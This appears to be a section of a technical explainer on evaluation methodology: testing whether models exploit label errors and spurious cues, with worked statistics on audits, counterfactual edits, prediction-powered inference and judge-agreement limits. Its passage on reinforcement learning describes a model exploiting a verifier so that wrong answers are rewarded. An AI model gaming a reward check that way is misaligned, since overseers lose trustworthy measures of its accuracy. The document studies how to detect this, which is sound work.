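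Real data contain milder versions of this. When Feng and colleagues gave the hypothesis-only model one extra word, the last noun of the premise, its accuracy rose to 74.6%, equivalent to solving 15% of the examples it had previously missed. One of these paired the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" with the word "camera". In similar training examples a child smiles at the camera, which pointed to the right answer, "contradiction". A baseline that fails therefore rules out only the patterns it could learn, and the researchers consider it infeasible to list every way a model might cheat.

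### Testing single features

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, offer a statistical test that covers thousands of features at once. If a word appears $n$ times and accompanies a particular label in a share $\hat p$ of those cases, then

$$z=\frac{\hat p-p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}},$$

where $p_0$ is the share to expect if the word carried no information about the label. With three equally common labels, $p_0$ is one third. Testing many words produces some large values by luck, so the researchers divided their permitted false-alarm rate of 1% by the 28,000 words in SNLI. A word then needs a $z$ of about 5. If it occurs 100 times, it must accompany one label at least 57% of the time, but if it occurs 10,000 times, 36% is enough.

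Many words passed, including common words such as "for" and "to", and the imbalance affected a model trained on SNLI. When the input was a single word, the probability the model gave a label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher, on average, for the 50 words most closely tied to that label than for the 50 least tied to it. One-word inputs are unnatural, so the effect in whole sentences may differ.

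The test's assumption that no single feature should predict the answer is false for many tasks. For example, "amazing" really is more common in favourable film reviews. Gardner and colleagues themselves mention that a phrase beginning with "of" almost never belongs to the verb "have", which is a fact about English grammar.

Length can also be a legitimate clue to quality. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.79 between summary length and human quality scores in one dataset. Adjusting a model judge for length on that dataset made it worse at finding the best summaries. A feature that passes the test may predict the truth or the labeller's mistakes, and only trusted labels can show which.

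### An audited random sample

The most direct test is to have experts label a few hundred randomly chosen items and compare the model's answers with both their labels and the reference labels. The experts should not see the reference labels. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) found that annotators accept a proposed class too readily, although working without a proposal took them about twice as long.

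Suppose that experts check 400 items in a yes-or-no task and find 10% of the labels wrong. The counts might be as follows.

| | Label right | Label wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 320 | 20 | 340 |
| Model wrong | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Total | 360 | 40 | 400 |

The model matches the label when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 340 times, so its given-label accuracy is 85%. Its true accuracy is also 85%, so comparing only those two figures would hide the effect of the label errors. The covariance is $0.80-0.85\times0.90=0.035$, and the correlated errors raised the score by twice that, or 7 points. If the model's mistakes had been unrelated to the labeller's, it would have scored 78%.

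The model matched 20 of the 40 wrong labels. With so few cases, the 95% margin of error on that rate is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{40}}\approx0.15,$$

so the true matching rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 65%. Narrowing the margin to five points would take about 380 wrong labels, and therefore an audit of some 3,800 items. The effect on the score is easier to pin down, because wrong labels make up only a tenth of the data. The 7 points are uncertain by about 3 either way.

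A matching rate also needs a baseline. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) tested five models on 59 passages, such as provisions of EU law, that had been published with an error and later officially corrected. Of the clear answers, 45% gave the erroneous version. Choosing at random between the two versions would give 50%, so this rate does not by itself show that the models had learned the errors. When shown both versions unlabeled, the models picked the corrected one 53.4% of the time, so they mostly could not tell which version applied.

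A model of similar ability that never trained on this labeller's output, like the ceiling model in the weak-to-strong experiments, gives a better baseline than the evaluated model's error rate on correctly labelled items. In the 400-item example, that error rate is 11%, which is probably too low because wrong labels tend to fall on hard items, where the model would make more mistakes anyway.

The matching rate is informative only if the sample is random. Lexicographers changed 211 word-sense labels in the benchmark described earlier, and GPT-5.5 gained credit on 190 of them and lost it on 5. Philippov and colleagues cite this as evidence that GPT-5.5 had not memorised the published labels. However, GPT-5.5's disagreements with the labels had determined which items the lexicographers reviewed, so wrong labels that it had reproduced were unlikely to be among the 211.

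Experts don't always supply a usable answer, either. The three lexicographers all chose the same meaning for only 35.5% of the 363 word-sense items they reviewed. Philippov and colleagues dropped 56 items because the reviewers disagreed too much or found that none of the listed meanings fitted. These items were unusually hard, and a random sample should have fewer of these problems, but an audit still needs a category for questions without a defensible answer. If the experts share one of the labeller's mistakes, the audit will count the wrong label as right, along with any model answer that matches it.

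### A second labeller with different weaknesses

Instead of correcting the labels, a developer can collect a second set from a labeller who is likely to make different mistakes, and rescore the same outputs against it. In the earlier example, the labeller favours long answers. Switching to one who makes random errors equally often lowers the length rule's score from 70% to 50% but leaves the perfect solver's at 80%.

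A model's score could also fall because the second labeller is less accurate, but that would normally lower the scores of other good models too. A fall is therefore informative when only one model shows it. SANDWiCH, the specialised word-sense system, lost 1.4 points when better labels replaced the standard ones, while the other ten systems all gained.

If the scores stay the same, that is reassuring only to the extent that the labellers make different mistakes. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, model judges used as second labellers missed about a third of the wrong labels that a human annotator found. On ImageNet-A they missed nearly all of them. In an example from Philippov and colleagues, all three leading models took "negotiation" in the phrase "negotiation text" to mean a discussion, as the existing label did, but all three lexicographers chose the meaning of negotiating as an activity. Any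 of those models would have confirmed the mistake if used as a second labeller.

Some benchmarks accept either labeller's answer when a label is in doubt. This gives credit for correct answers that the old label had marked wrong, and it raised the best model's accuracy by 10.5 points in one sample in *Hard or Mislabeled?* But a model still gets credit for matching the old label's mistakes, so this scoring can't show whether the model is exploiting them.

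### Changing the cue but not the truth

Developers can test a suspected cue by editing it and seeing what changes. To check whether a labeller favours length, they could take 100 short, wrong answers and pad each one without altering its substance. If the labeller passed none of the originals but passes 40 of the padded versions, length is causing label errors. If a model trained on those labels also rates the padded versions higher, it has learned to use length. If the model's verdicts change but the labeller's do not, this suggests that the model has learned a shortcut rather than the labeller's errors.

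Editing a cue gives better evidence of cause than a correlation does, but only about that cue. The edit must also leave the right answer unchanged, which is hard to ensure. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) used a model to rewrite problems in four ways meant to preserve the answer, and kept a rewrite only if three models from other families all reached the original answer.

| Kind of rewrite | Checked | Survived |
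|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | 465 | 88% |
| Added distractions | 480 | 82% |
| Changed names | 422 | 77% |
| Changed domain | 351 | 74% |

Every kind of rewrite fell short of the 90% target the researchers had set in advance. Some rewrites probably changed the problem, while others may only have made it too hard for one of the solvers. Without this check, a model that correctly answered an altered problem would seem to have been fooled by the wording.

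Developers can also edit examples to build a test set in which the cue no longer predicts the label. These edits deliberately change the right answer, and the proportion of answers changed matters. Suppose 70% of the reviews containing a certain word are favourable. If developers reverse the verdict of every review but leave the word in place, 30% will be favourable, and the word will be as informative as before, but in the opposite direction. If they reverse half of the reviews, the favourable share will be $0.5\times0.7+0.5\times0.3$, or 50%, and the word will predict nothing.

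Gardner and colleagues derive the general condition. If $s$ is the probability that an edit changes the right answer and $e_i$ the probability that it adds or removes word $i$, the word stops predicting the answer in the edited examples when

$$\frac{1+e_i}{s}=2.$$

In BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, edits by earlier researchers had an average ratio of 1.94, and almost all the single-word patterns disappeared. In a collection of film reviews, the ratio was close to 1 and the patterns were about as strong after editing. In both cases, someone trustworthy has to label the edited examples, because the original labeller would repeat the old errors.

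### Watching a trusted measure during training

All of these tests examine a finished model. During reinforcement learning, the model's answers keep changing, so trusted verdicts on earlier answers are little help in judging current ones. Developers can set aside a few hundred questions, have the model answer them at regular intervals, and each time pay experts to grade the answers or run a stricter automatic check. They can then plot the measured accuracy alongside the reward. In the controlled experiments described earlier, a reward that kept rising while true accuracy stalled or fell indicated that the model was exploiting the verifier.

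The gap between the two lines can hide errors that cancel out. If $a$ is the model's true accuracy on these questions, and TPR and FPR are the verifier's acceptance rates for right and wrong answers, then

$$\text{average reward}-a=(1-a)\,\text{FPR}-a\,(1-\text{TPR}).$$

If a verifier accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones, a model that is right 60% of the time gets an average reward of 60%. The lines for reward and accuracy meet, even though 12% of all answers are wrong but rewarded. It is better to plot the false-positive rate too, because it will rise if the model learns a trick that gets wrong answers accepted.

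Small changes in accuracy on the trusted questions mean little. With 200 questions, an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about seven points either way, though using the same questions each time makes comparisons between checkpoints more precise. The accuracy also becomes less reliable once developers use it to choose a checkpoint, because they will tend to pick one that scored well partly by chance. Using a separate set of questions for the final evaluation avoids this.

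The same method can show whether a remedy works in supervised training. On language tasks where the student was much larger than its supervisor, Burns and colleagues found that using correct labels to decide when to stop training recovered about 15 more percentage points of the performance gap than using the supervisor's labels. When they added a confidence term, the advantage shrank to about 5 points, which suggests that the student was learning fewer of the supervisor's errors. They call stopping on correct labels "cheating" because nobody would have such labels in the situation they were modelling.

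### Correcting a score with a few trusted labels

A developer may have thousands of cheap verdicts from a model judge and a few hundred from experts. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines them. Write $\tilde s_i$ for the judge's verdict on answer $i$ (1 if it accepts, 0 if not) and $s_i$ for the trusted verdict. With $N$ answers that only the judge has graded and $n$ that both have graded, the estimate of true accuracy is

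$$\hat\theta=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde s_i+\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}(s_j-\tilde s_j).$$

The estimate is the judge's score, corrected for the judge's average error. Suppose the judge accepts 76% of 10,000 answers. On another 400, chosen at random, it accepts 300, but experts find that only 272 of the 400 are right. The judge's score on this sample is 7 points too high, so the corrected estimate is 69%. If the judge accepted 40 wrong answers and rejected 12 right ones in the sample, the estimate has a margin of error of about 3.6 points, compared with 4.6 for the expert verdicts alone.

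Unlike the corrections for a known error rate discussed earlier, PPI does not assume that the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the model's. Those corrections raised the length rule's score from 70% to 83%. The rule would score about 20 points too high on the audited answers, so PPI would lower its score to roughly 50%, the correct value.

The trusted sample must come from the model under test. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows what can happen when it doesn't. An older method, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, subtracts the judge's false-positive rate from its acceptance rate and divides the result by J, the difference between the judge's acceptance rates for right and wrong answers. Fiedler tried measuring those rates once and reusing them for every model, with Mistral Large as the judge, on two subjects from a multiple-choice exam. The table shows Gemma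 3's lead over Qwen 2.5, in percentage points.

| Estimate | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Judge's raw verdicts | −4.6 | −12.7 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −8.9 | −33.0 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −3.7 | −0.2 |
| PPI++, separate trusted samples | −0.9 | +14.9 |

In biology, J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. Using one set of rates for both models made the comparison worse than no correction, and the whole 95% interval, from −49 to −19, favoured the wrong model. Using separate rates removed this false confidence, but the interval was more than 100 points wide because dividing by a J near zero magnifies sampling error.

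PPI++ is a version of PPI that gives the judge less weight when its verdicts are uninformative. It got the direction of the difference right but overestimated its size, and its interval, from 6 to 24, excluded the true value. Since PPI is unbiased when the trusted items are a random sample, the questions in the trusted set most likely happened to favour Gemma. A second judge gave nearly the same overestimate, which is consistent with this explanation. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and making weaker claims when it is low or differs between models.

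Sampling can also be non-random by design, as when a leaderboard uses previous votes to choose the next pair of models. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most work on PPI assumes earlier results do not influence which items people label, so such a leaderboard needs a modified method.

### How many expert labels can a judge save?

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove a limit on what any unbiased correction of this kind can save. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones, the judge can make each trusted label worth at most

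$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

labels, however many verdicts it supplies. In the example with 400 expert verdicts, $\rho^2$ is 0.48, so they could be worth at most about 770.

Their main theorem shows that if a judge's verdicts are right no more often than the evaluated model's answers, $\rho^2$ is at most one half, and the judge can at best double the value of the trusted labels. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right and a judge makes 100 mistakes in grading them. Even if the judge catches all 100 wrong answers, it must also reject 100 right ones, so half of its rejections are mistaken. Then $\rho^2$ is 0.44, and the judge multiplies the value of the trusted labels by 1.8. A judge that accepted every answer would also be right 90% of the time, but it would not reduce the number of trusted labels needed.

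High agreement with experts is a poor guide to a judge's usefulness and doesn't guarantee a correct ranking. A judge that agrees with the truth on 95% of answers can score each model up to 5 points too high or too low, so its raw scores can't reliably rank models less than 10 points apart.

In practice, the savings were usually smaller than the limit. When Dorner and colleagues tested several judges on a general knowledge exam, the savings factor stayed below two except when the leading models judged a much weaker one. It came close to two for some models when GPT-4 compared chatbot replies. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with 68.3% of human preferences between chatbot replies. If each reply won equally often and the judge's mistakes were split evenly between them, $\rho^2$ would be 0.13, and using the judge would help only as much as collecting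 about 16% more human labels.

A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model can reduce the number of expert labels needed by up to a factor of four. The method is therefore more useful where checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or where the model under test is weak. Dorner and colleagues found that using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts helped somewhat. The theorem also applies to human graders. If crowdworkers are wrong more often than the model they grade, collecting more of their labels can't replace expert ones.

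### Consistency checks without an answer key

When there are no trusted labels, disagreement between graders can still prove that some verdicts are wrong, because two different verdicts on the same question can't both be right. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, builds an alarm on this principle and illustrates it with 25 pairs of chatbot replies. GPT-4 and a panel of the benchmark's authors each said which reply was better or called a tie. They disagreed on 9 pairs. At most one of them can be right about each of those, so between them they gave at most 41 correct verdicts out of 50, and their accuracies can't both be above 82%.

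The full method lets the user set a requirement, such as that each grader must be right on more than half the items of every type. A program then checks every possible combination of first-reply wins, second-reply wins and ties in the unknown answer key. If no combination would allow both graders to meet the requirement, at least one must fall short, though the method doesn't show which one.

Corrada-Emmanuel reports that the 25 pairs set off this alarm, but the published counts don't support that. If the correct verdicts were 4 wins for the first reply, 16 for the second and 5 ties, GPT-4 could have been right on 3, 10 and 5 of them, and the authors on 4, 16 and 3. Both would then meet the requirement. Measured against the votes of human experts, each grader did fail on at least one type of item, but their disagreements alone don't prove that either failed. A correct program would still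 raise no false alarms.

The alarm doesn't go off when graders agree, even if they share a mistake. Corrada-Emmanuel acknowledges that adding the reference labels as another grader doesn't help if the labels contain the same mistake. A model that reproduces every error in its labels agrees with them wherever they are wrong, so checking for disagreement between the two can't detect those errors.
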